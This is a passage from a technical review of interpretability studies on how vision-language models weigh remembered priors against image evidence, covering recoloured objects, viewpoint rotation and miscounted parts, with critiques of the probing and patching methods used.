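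The perception prior could include both greater sensitivity to differences between objects and a bias toward common ones. Han and colleagues built a test that asks which of four things appears in an image, and the model trained on web pages did best, especially with small and medium-sized objects. Web pages mention many different objects, which may have taught the model to make finer distinctions, much like a sensitivity effect. The model may also have learned which objects are common and guessed accordingly. Repeating the test without the images would show how much guessing contributes.

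A better score on questions about images is weak evidence of better vision, because guessing can contribute a great deal to the score. Han and colleagues added a training phase in which the models learned to answer questions about images they did not receive. This raised the final averages of the two large models by about 0.9 points, roughly two-thirds of the gain from the balanced mixture. Knowledge scores rose most, while OCR & Chart scores fell. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models on six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A text-only model fine-tuned on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark scored higher than the frontier models and radiologists who could see the X-rays.

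A model's answers about images it was never given reveal its expectations, but these need not match how common things are in the world. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal. This may reflect which images people write or ask about. Gemini was also trained on images, so its expectations may not come from text alone.

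In a VLM, knowledge learned from text is initially in the language model's weights, so it can act only after the vision encoder unless later training also changes the encoder. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that distinguish answers a VLM would also have given without the image. Their probes found a difference in the language model but not in the encoder or the projection. The lack of a difference in those earlier stages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the matched examples paired two wordings of a question about the same image, for which the encoder's output is identical. Han and colleagues' scores cannot be used to tell whether knowledge from text shifts the image tokens inside the language model. An image of a blue strawberry is a better test.

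### Turning around in a room described in words

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, isolated one spatial ability, keeping track of which way one is facing. For example, a model reads that it sees a plate, turns left by 90 degrees and sees a faucet, turns right by 180 degrees and sees a wardrobe, and then turns left by 90 degrees. It has to name what it sees now, which in this case is the plate again. If it has not faced that way before, it should answer "unknown". The researchers picked the objects at random from a list of 100, so knowing what rooms usually contain does not help.

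People answered every question correctly. When the models had to answer immediately, the VLM did better than the text-only model of the same family and size in four of five comparisons. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.2% and Qwen3-8B scored 41.0%. In the fifth comparison, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.8% and its VLM counterpart scored 59.8%. Visual training may therefore help with spatial problems in text, but not always, and the paired models may differ in more than their exposure to images. The best VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, had little difficulty when it could reason in writing first, scoring 96.6%.

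Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each turn. In most layers, the probes identified the direction and angle of the turn with over 99% accuracy, but the text states both. The direction the model should now be facing is more informative because the model has to compute it from all the turns so far. The probes identified this direction poorly at every layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. Even the moderate scores may overstate what the model computes, since the correct direction after the first turn depends only on that turn. The researchers describe no baseline with an untrained model or shuffled labels.

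They then used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces the output of one attention head while holding the other components fixed. The replacement output came from a run in which the last turn went the other way. Only a few heads had much effect on the answer, and nearly all of them were in the last eight layers. Disabling the most important heads lowered accuracy sharply, while disabling random heads did not. One head attended to all the candidate objects, and two others attended mainly to the object the model then named.

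Yang and colleagues conclude that the model works out which way it is facing but fails to connect this direction to the right object. The patching results support the idea that the model chooses between objects at a late stage, but they do not show that this stage causes the errors, because the probes suggest that the model often encoded the direction itself poorly.

A different late head attended strongly to the word "unknown", even when other heads had selected an object. Disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%. The head also attended to the Chinese translation of "unknown", but not to unrelated words the researchers had told the model to use instead. This preference is the closest thing in the study to a stored expectation, and it favours a type of answer rather than any arrangement of the room. Yang and colleagues suggest that it comes from training the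 model to be cautious.

Finally, they fine-tuned only the 32 most important heads, using text alone. The 7-billion-parameter VLM's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 78.7% on the rotation task and from 44.8% to 48.4% on a separate test of viewpoints in pictures. A smaller VLM gained only 0.3 points on the picture test. Training on text can improve a spatial skill that a model also uses with images, as Han and colleagues propose for reasoning. However, most of the improvement did not carry over to pictures.

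## Vision-language models: objects in the wrong colour

When a VLM processes a photograph of a blue strawberry, what its language model learned about strawberries from text conflicts with the information in its image tokens. Several groups have examined the internals of VLMs during this conflict, most of them using the same collection of pictures.

### The Visual-Counterfact pictures

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) created this collection, called Visual-Counterfact, in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They first listed objects that have a usual colour. For 190 objects, they took the colour from a survey in which at least 30% of participants had mentioned it when listing the object's features. For the others, they took it from the language model GPT-4o. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* included an object only if at least 8 of 11 people agreed on its colour. Golovanevsky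 and colleagues describe no such check on GPT-4o's colours, so the prior may be weak for some objects.

They then found a photograph of each object on a white background and changed the object's hue, but not its brightness or saturation, so a blue strawberry keeps the seeds, texture and shading of the red one. They picked the new colour at random from the five common colours that were least probable for that object according to one VLM, LLaVA-Next. This produced 575 pairs of ordinary and recoloured pictures. A second part of the collection reverses the relative sizes of objects, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry.

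Golovanevsky and colleagues showed the pictures to three VLMs and asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" On the first question, the models were right for 82% to 84% of the recoloured pictures and 82% to 87% of the ordinary ones. Most errors were between similar hues, such as gold and orange. On the second question, accuracy was 84% to 87% with ordinary pictures but 38% to 47% with recoloured ones. The picture interfered with recalling an object's usual colour much more than memory of that colour interfered with reading the picture.

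### Where the answer changes

To see how the answers formed, Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer. When they showed LLaVA-Next a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and late layers, but "blue" overtook it in the final ones. When they asked what colour this strawberry was, "blue" was ahead by the middle layers and "red" rose only slightly. They conclude that the models start from memory and later override it with the picture.

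That sequence describes LLaVA-Next better than the other two models. On the question about most strawberries, the leading colour changed in 58% of LLaVA-Next's examples, compared with 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In Janus-Pro, changes towards the usual colour were more common than changes away from it. An early "red" may also come from the bias of the logit lens. And the correct answer to a question about most strawberries is the usual colour, so "red" should rise at some point. The slight rise when the question is about the strawberry in the image is more interesting, because answering that question doesn't require memory.

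The researchers also found a way to switch the models between the two sources. They took the last token's activation for the question about "this" object, subtracted its activation for the question about "most" objects, and averaged the difference over the recoloured pictures. Adding this *steering vector* at a few consecutive layers changed the answer from the usual colour to the one in the picture in 90% to 94% of cases. Subtracting it produced the reverse change in only 46% to 57%. The most effective layers were between 11 and 22 in models with about 30 layers.

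In LLaVA-Next, the first vector raised attention to the image tokens by up to 40%, compared with 13% from changing only the question. The vector captures the difference between two questions, so this result shows that a model can still change its source fairly late, but not where it stores either colour.

### The heads behind the remembered colour

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the components responsible for this choice. They showed five models 467 of the recoloured pictures and asked what colour the object was "here" or "usually". The models answered the "here" question correctly for at least 86% of the pictures. On the "usually" question, accuracy ranged from 17.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-VL to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Larger models did better within each family, but LLaVA-NeXT, which also has 7 billion parameters, scored only 21.7%.

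The internal analysis used only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. The results therefore cover only successful recall, and recall usually failed in most of these models.

Lietzow and colleagues first patched the last token's residual stream from one question's run into the other's. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, beginning between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. The colour in the picture also took effect earlier. Patching from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in the opposite direction. The researchers take this to mean that models output the colour in the picture by default and need extra computation to output the object's usual colour from memory.

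They then patched each attention head separately and calculated its restoration score, the share of the between-run difference that the patch restored. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads stood out. Most of these were *promoting* heads, which moved the answer towards that of the run they were patched from, and the rest were *suppressing* heads, which moved it away.

Setting all the promoting heads to zero at the last position changed between 68% and 96% of the "usually" answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. It changed only between 0.8% and 7.5% of the "here" answers. General damage would have affected both questions, so the role of these heads is more specific to recall. Zeroing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers.

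The models differed in how much they depended on any single head. In the smaller PaliGemma, zeroing one head changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers, while zeroing any single head in the larger Qwen-VL changed at most 9.4%. MLP sublayers mattered less than heads in every model, although zeroing them still changed 74% of the "usually" answers in the smaller Qwen-VL. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that these sublayers strengthen the remembered colour after the heads have selected it.

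When the question asks for the usual colour, the stored colour affects the answer through a few heads in the second half of the network, which is strong evidence that the model adds it late. A model that answers "red" when asked about the picture might use the same heads, but this experiment did not include such cases.

### Routing and writing

The selected heads seem to serve two functions. *Routing heads* change which information reaches the last position. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads' share of attention on image tokens was 0.19 to 0.24 higher for "here" than for "usually". In PaliGemma, this share hardly depended on the question, but the heads mattered just as much, so the difference must lie in the content they read rather than in where they attend.

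*Writing heads* come later and add the answer itself to the residual stream. To find them, Lietzow and colleagues subtracted a head's output under "usually" from its output under "here" and used the output matrix to see which words the difference favoured. For a few late heads, the colour in the picture was among the top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. For most of the other selected heads, it was almost never among them, although the "usually" answers depended on those heads too.

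To test whether the heads handled more than colour, the researchers repeated the analysis with pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of scenes that defy common sense. One shows a snowplough clearing sand. A model should answer "sand" when asked what the plough clears here, and "snow" when asked what such a plough generally clears. Each model gave different answers to the two questions for between 17 and 33 pictures. Selecting heads from scratch on these pictures recovered most of the promoting heads from the colour experiment, including all 12 in the larger PaliGemma and 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT. Zeroing the new set changed 38% to 59% of the "generally" answers and 4% to 14% of the "here" answers. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

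### How much depends on the choice of question?

Both experiments compare two questions about the same picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may therefore partly reflect how a model handles the words "here" and "usually", rather than how it settles a conflict between picture and memory. They propose combining both questions with both versions of each picture. A head that settles conflicts should then matter more in the conflicting case than expected from its separate responses to the question and the picture.

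They have not run that experiment, but they ran a control that keeps the question fixed and swaps the ordinary picture with the recoloured one. They used this control to select heads again, then zeroed the promoting ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Heads found by swapping questions: "usually" | Same heads: "here" | Heads found by swapping pictures: "usually" | Same heads: "here" |
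|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues note that even these heads changed only 1.8% to 40.6% of the "here" answers, well below the 68% to 96% of "usually" answers changed in the main experiment. They conclude that answers based on the picture are more robust. But in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads found by swapping pictures affected the "here" answers far more than the "usually" answers, so the imbalance in the main experiment depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads in those models.

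An answer can also survive ablation because the model has a backup route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* describes one in Qwen3-VL 4B. Patching showed that when this model names an object in a photograph, the last token normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens. But blocking the last token's attention to the image tokens did not reduce accuracy, because the question tokens also held the object's identity and the model could use them instead. The "here" answers may survive the loss of the promoting heads for a similar reason, even if those heads normally contribute to them.

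### When memory wins

If a VLM applies a stored colour prior unprompted, it should sometimes answer questions about a picture with the object's usual colour instead of the colour shown. VLMs seldom make this error with recoloured photographs, but they make it more often with uncoloured drawings. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, collected black-and-white outlines of 220 objects from the Visual-Counterfact list and coloured in between 0% and 100% of each outline. They asked five VLMs and 173 people what colour the object in the image was.

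When an outline had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still named the object's usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did, but the people chose between three buttons, one of which was "white", so the right answer may have been more obvious to them. The models did not name colours that weren't there for plain shapes such as pentagons, which suggests that knowledge about the objects caused the errors. When the usual colour covered 20% of an outline, every model named that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white".

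These results come only from the models' answers, so they do not show at what stage memory overrode the image. One written explanation from GPT-5-mini suggests that it happened late. The model wrote that an object must be at least half red to count as red, described an apple as mostly white, and then answered "red". Such explanations are not a reliable record of a model's computation, but the model evidently had the information that the apple was mostly white.

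Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for the cause of such errors inside ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model about the colour in 493 recoloured Visual-Counterfact pictures and used the logit lens to compare the logits of the shown colour and the usual one. On average, the shown colour took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. They counted an example as following the prior if the usual colour had the higher logit at the end of the network. A minority of examples did so in every model, from 22 of 493 in LLaVA-OneVision to 212 in the smaller InternVL2.

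If the encoding were at fault, the activations should contain less information about the shown colour when the model followed the prior. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues first measured the distance between the last token's activations for the recoloured and ordinary pictures. In six models, this distance did not differ significantly between examples where the model followed the prior and those where it didn't. In three others, the distance was larger when the model followed the prior. It was smaller only in the smaller LLaVA-v1.5.

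Linear probes trained on seven of the models to detect the altered colour scored at least 0.86 only a tenth of the way through the network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes were about equally confident whether the model followed the picture or the prior. In LLaVA-v1.5, for example, their average confidence was 0.653 in the first case and 0.650 in the second.

A higher logit for the usual colour does not mean that the model gave it as its answer, which weakens the comparison. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the shown colour typically ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words, so these models would probably have produced another word first, such as "The". InternVL2's logits favoured the shown colour in only 57% of examples, but when the researchers scored its answers on 293 of the pictures, 83.6% were right. The model probably answered many of the 212 examples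 counted as failures correctly.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.847 between a model's success rate and its final logit gap. This adds little, for a related reason. They define success by whether the gap is positive, so the two measures are bound to correlate.

Even so, the probe results make it unlikely that these models give the usual colour because they failed to encode the one in the picture. The results do not rule out a small content shift. If every blue banana were encoded as slightly yellow, the probes could still detect the altered colour, and their confidence would be the same whichever answer the model gave. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recommend probes trained on specific colours as a more targeted test.

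### Two results about the last position

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched activations from the ordinary picture into the run with the recoloured one, at a layer shortly before the shown colour usually took the lead. They did this in nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. Patching every position changed the answer from the shown colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Patching only the image tokens produced most of this effect, and all of it in the three largest models. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, and patching only the last token changed at most 1%.

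The model could have changed its answers to "yellow" without using memory, because the patch came from a picture of a yellow banana. The researchers nevertheless describe the changed answers as following the prior. The experiment does show that, at this depth, the answer still depends on the colour in the image tokens.

The result for the last token seems to contradict Lietzow and colleagues, who changed many answers by patching only that position. One difference is that they swapped questions instead of pictures, so both of their runs had the same image tokens and their patch only had to change which colour the model reported. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues inserted a last token from the yellow banana's run into a run whose image tokens still encoded a blue banana. If information about the colour had not yet reached the last token at that layer, later layers would have moved "blue" into it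 from the image tokens.

Whether colour information has reached the last position depends on the layer. In the three models for which they give the layer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched layers 12 of 32, 19 of 32 and 18 of 28. Lietzow and colleagues patched every layer. In their control with swapped pictures, patching the last position changed the answer, again mainly in the second half of the network. Swapping pictures therefore cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, and the difference in depth probably matters more. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* supports this, since in its object-naming task the last token also drew information from the image tokens in late layers. The layers in the two studies overlap somewhat, so the best check would be to run both experiments on one model.

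For the same reason, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that patching the last token does not work in VLMs. It works once the information has reached that token.

### Do the image tokens themselves carry the usual colour?

All of this concerns how a model chooses between two colours. The image tokens of a blue banana carry enough blue for the model to report it, but they might also carry some yellow. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) cites studies that found that people's knowledge of an object can affect the colour they perceive. Chen and colleagues tested whether vision encoders represent an object's usual colour even when the picture has no colour.

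They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colours. They turned the pictures grey and evened out the brightness, so that a probe could not rely on yellow things tending to be light. For each of five encoders, they averaged the activations over all image patches and trained a linear probe to predict the usual colour. They tested the probe only on kinds of object absent from its training set, so a probe that had learned only the colours of particular objects, such as bananas, would have failed.

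The best probe of the encoder DINOv2 was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 77.0% for colour pictures and 14% for always choosing the most common colour. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better, up to 48.0%. The other encoders, including some trained without any text, also scored above the 14% baseline, so the effect does not require captions that mention colours.

The grey pictures might have retained traces of the original colour, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on grey versions of the recoloured pictures in Visual-Counterfact. Probes could hardly recover the artificial colour, but they could recover the usual one. A second set of probes identified the object. In the later layers of most encoders, the colour probe predicted, in about 55% to 65% of cases, the usual colour of whatever object the other probe had identified, even if that identification was wrong.

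The encoders thus contain information from which a simple classifier can work out an object's usual colour. This falls well short of showing a content shift, because Chen and colleagues trained the probes on usual colours, so the probes may have learned the link between object and colour during that training. If an encoder represented a grey fern only as a leafy plant, a probe trained to associate leafy plants with green could still produce the fern's usual colour. The encoder would not have to represent the fern as greener than a grey mug. Chen and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they set out to study what can be decoded through an object's identity.

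A shift could also arise after the encoder, in the layers of the language model. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the image tokens in an 18-layer PaliGemma, a different model from the two that Lietzow and colleagues tested. The tokens changed very little in each of the first ten layers, after which the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output fell to about 0.91. When the researchers replaced the image tokens in layers 15 to 17 with their versions from layers 2 to 4, the model's output barely changed. The average difference between the word probabilities with and without the replacement was 0.20, on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 34.23 when they replaced the text tokens in the same way.

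If the language model made its representation of a blue strawberry substantially redder between those layers, and the answer depended on the redder version, this replacement should have had a larger effect. But the evidence is indirect. Shanbhag and colleagues used ordinary pictures and did not ask about colour. A cosine similarity of 0.91 still corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and changes can add up over several layers. A shift in colour might also change only a small part of a vector that encodes many other properties. By layer 15, the relevant image information may already have been copied to other positions, and replacing image tokens in the middle layers had a somewhat larger effect (0.89).

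PaliGemma is also unusual because the question can influence its image tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues measured some attention from these tokens to the text that follows them, which a causal mask would prevent. If the same is true of the versions that Lietzow and colleagues tested, it might explain why their routing heads attend to the image equally under both questions but pass on different information. Either way, the 18-layer PaliGemma is a poor guide to models whose image tokens cannot receive information from the question.

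A sound test would need a colour probe that has not learned objects' usual colours. Researchers could train it on mugs, cars and plain shapes, with every colour equally common for every object, and then apply it to strawberries and cucumbers in the same purple. Suppose the probe decoded a redder colour from the strawberry's image tokens than from a purple mug's, and a greener colour from the cucumber's. If an untrained encoder showed neither difference, the objects' usual colours would have shifted the encoded colours. Applying the probe at each layer would show whether the shift began in the encoder or in the language model. None of these studies ran such a test, so a content shift for colour in VLMs remains untested.

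## Vision-language models: wrong counts and unused evidence

VLMs usually identify the colour of a blue strawberry correctly, but they do much worse at counting when a picture shows an unusual number of parts. Every patch of the strawberry shows that it is blue, but to count a chicken's legs, a model has to find them and combine information from different patches. It can also output the usual number without counting.

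### Familiar things with an extra part

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures of well-known things with small changes, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo or a third leg on a chicken. On 66 unaltered pictures, every model identified the subject and counted its parts correctly. On the altered pictures, average accuracy across seven kinds of task was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers would have been correct for the unaltered version. Accuracy for birds with a third leg was 1.01%.

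The questions were neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") and did not suggest the wrong answer. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count, because the usual number was also the right one.

Some of the errors come from patterns within the image rather than from stored facts. In one task, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell. Since the researchers had invented the grids, the expectation must have come from the other cells.

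Removing the backgrounds of altered pictures raised accuracy by 21.09 points. The researchers describe this as nearly doubling it, so the baseline for this comparison must have been somewhat higher than 17.05%. They conclude that the background makes models more likely to give the usual answer. This is plausible, but a plain background may also make parts easier to count. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

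### Newer models and smaller counts

Some of those tasks required counting many objects, such as the pieces on a chessboard. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most counts small. The researchers generated 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in one local edit, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Across 16 VLMs, average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%.

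The newest models also had this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, behind the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. The researchers switched off reasoning for these tests, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers to altered pictures and another wrong number in 11.4%. Each question had four options. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the usual count would have made up about 17% of answers. When the models had to write the number themselves, they gave the usual count in 39.3% of answers.

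Limited counting ability still contributes to the errors. On altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. A Bayesian observer would rely more on its prior as its counting became less reliable, so poor counting and a strong prior can produce the same errors.

The models gave the usual count more often when the edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added one (22% to 36%). This also fits Bayes' rule to some extent, since a missing leg could be hidden behind another, while an extra leg is hard to explain away. But Alzahrani and colleagues checked that the edited regions were fully visible, and the edits rarely misled people.

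They also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results hardly changed, so the picture alone is enough to trigger the expectation. But the picture may only identify the parrot, and the language model may then supply a fact about parrots that it learned from text. The result therefore does not establish the researchers' inference that the knowledge must originate on the vision side.

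*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops on PriVE-Bench, which covers counts, missing parts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Counting was the hardest area, with an average of 77.9% of answers across eight models following the prior. The prompts made the test deliberately severe by drawing attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture.

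### Is the true count encoded?

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the activations of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL while the models answered questions from Vo and colleagues' collection. At each layer, they trained a small nonlinear probe to predict a number from 1 to 9 from the activation at the last position of the prompt. They then examined the errors in which the model gave the usual count.

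In 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples gave the true count more than half of its probability at some intermediate layer. In later layers, the probes switched to the usual count and did not switch back.

A probe choosing among nine numbers is unlikely to guess the right one by chance at any given layer, but an error qualified if the probe was right at just one layer. A more serious concern is that every altered bird in the collection has three legs and every altered mammal has five. A probe trained on these pictures could therefore predict "three" from signs of a bird and of editing, even if the model encodes no count. Training probes on unfamiliar shapes with varying numbers of parts would avoid this problem.

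A probe at the last position cannot show what caused the remaining errors, about half for the smaller model and three-eighths for the larger. The image tokens may contain the extra leg even if no count reached the last position. The model may have recalled a count instead of computing one. Or the encoder may have represented a three-legged bird much like a two-legged one, which would be a content shift.

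### How much the extra leg changes the answer

Zhou and colleagues also compared 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the altered ones. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the edit moved the probe towards the new count and how far it moved the model's logits. These two shifts were weakly related in layers 12 to 23 (a slope of 0.123) but strongly related in layers 24 to 35 (0.876). The larger Qwen model and a LLaVA model also showed a stronger relation in late layers. Part of this difference between layers is expected, because less processing separates a late activation from the output.

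Patching gives more direct evidence. The researchers ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the ordinary picture and replaced the activation at the last position with the one from the altered picture. They measured how much this raised the new count's logit relative to the usual count's:

| Point of replacement | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
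| After the final layer | 0.301 |

The last figure measures the whole effect of the edit, because replacing the final activation reproduces the output for the altered picture. Logit differences are logarithms of odds, so an extra leg or stripe multiplied the odds of the right count by only e^0.301, or about 1.35, on average. If the usual count was 20 times as probable as the new one before the edit, it was still about 15 times as probable afterwards. In the strawberry calculation at the start, the image multiplied the odds of blue by 30.

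This is good evidence that the model makes little use of the edit, even though probes can often decode the true count. The evidence is weaker for Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the model computes the count midway and then doesn't use it. As in the patching experiments on colour, a patch before layer 27 might have little effect because layer 27 then reads the ordinary picture from the other positions and overrides the patch. Patching the image tokens as well would help settle the question.

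### Estimating the share of unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how many VLM errors occur even though the model has encoded the evidence it needs. They asked models about the colour, material or shape of an object in an ordinary photograph. Their probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's outline and records, at each layer, how highly the correct word ranks against alternatives such as other colours. A simple classifier combines these ranks, and a second probe checks that the model has encoded the object itself.

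The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture, which should hide much of the evidence, and ran the probes again:

share of errors with encoded evidence ≥ 1 − (share where the probes find nothing) / (share where they find nothing after noise)

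The lower bound assumes that the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when noise has partly hidden it. For LLaVA, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.77. For Qwen, the bound was 61.0%.

The assumption could fail if the probe indicated evidence of white when the model had encoded only the shape, as in the earlier example of the plate. Noise hides the shape too, so the noisy pictures would understate how often this error occurs, and the bound would be too high. Calculating the bound separately for objects with unusual colours would reduce this problem, because their shape would suggest the wrong colour.

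Even if the estimate is right, it covers failures with many causes. A model may overlook the right object or confuse it with a neighbour without any prior playing a role. The study also did not include counting, which requires the model to compute the answer from several places in the image.

### A challenge from yes-or-no questions

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, argues that decodable answers of this kind may have no influence on the output. The evidence comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in a picture. In its harder version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those shown, such as a chair next to a table. Zhang applied the logit lens to the last position in three VLMs and checked whether the correct word ranked first at any layer within a window of 12 to 21 layers. It did in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of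 Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

These high hit rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because there are only two possible answers and one layer is enough for a hit. Zhang reports hits in 95% to 100% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but in under 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". This suggests an even simpler explanation, since a lens that showed "yes" midway through the model for every picture would produce the same pattern. In LLaVA, 148 of the 200 errors (74%) were wrong "no" answers, which nearly matches the hit rate of 74.5%.

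This explanation fits the other two models less well. In a separate breakdown, 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and 16 of InternVL3's 116 had a hit. These rates also conflict with the figure of under 5%. A useful control would check how often the lens shows "yes" midway when a model correctly answers "no". If it nearly always does, the midway "yes" is weak evidence of what the model encoded from the picture.

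Zhang then used patching to test whether the midway signal affects the output. For each error, Zhang replaced the activation at a whole layer with the activation from a different example that the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3.

The choice of source runs makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model says there is none. The correct answer is "yes". Zhang used only source runs with the opposite correct answer, so the source must be a picture for which the model correctly said "no". Its activations support the answer the model has already given, so inserting them should not produce "yes", even if the signal at that layer strongly influences the output.

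Zhang chose opposite answers so that a source could not simply transfer its own answer. But testing whether an encoded answer affects the output requires a source that carries that answer. Zhou and colleagues' patches met this requirement because they came from pictures that showed the new count. For yes-or-no questions, researchers could use sources with either answer and compare the effects layer by layer.

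Patching single attention heads gave almost no corrections in LLaVA or Qwen either. Zhang reports 12,600 patched runs for Qwen, but the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, so the scale of that test is unclear. In InternVL3, patching one head corrected 13 of 50 errors in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. In the second sample, patching in random noise of the same size corrected 7 errors and patching in zeros corrected 5, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the head rather than from information in the source run.

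In another experiment, Zhang added LLaVA's midway logits to its final ones. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers that had a hit, but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant push towards "yes" would do the same, so the result does not show that the midway signal is useful. Such a push would also spoil some correct "no" answers, and Zhang does not claim that the method raises overall accuracy. The study therefore does not establish that the models had encoded the right answer or that such encodings have no effect.

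### Directing attention to the evidence

If a model has the evidence but underuses it, strengthening its access to that evidence should help. Alzahrani and colleagues found that correct answers to altered pictures came with 35.2% more attention to the counted parts in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% more in Gemma-3-4B. To test whether this attention affects the answers, they added log α to the attention scores of those parts in selected heads. This multiplies the parts' weights by α before all the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If the parts receive 2% of a head's attention and α is 3, their share rises to 0.06 / (0.98 + 0.06), or about 5.8%. In some versions, they also blocked attention to the rest of the picture.

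The table compares this with three other ways of helping the models. Changes are in percentage points on altered pictures.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

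All four changes moved answers in the expected direction, but even the largest gain closed only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. The 3.3-point gain from changing attention may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. They acknowledge that their search was limited and that other settings might work better. This evidence suggests that too little attention to the parts is a minor cause, or at least one that reweighting a few heads can't fix.

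The blurring result supports the idea that recognising the subject triggers the usual count. The effect of blurring was weak, but this is poor evidence against the idea, because the remaining parts often still reveal the subject. For example, a sharp picture of a bird's leg still suggests a bird.

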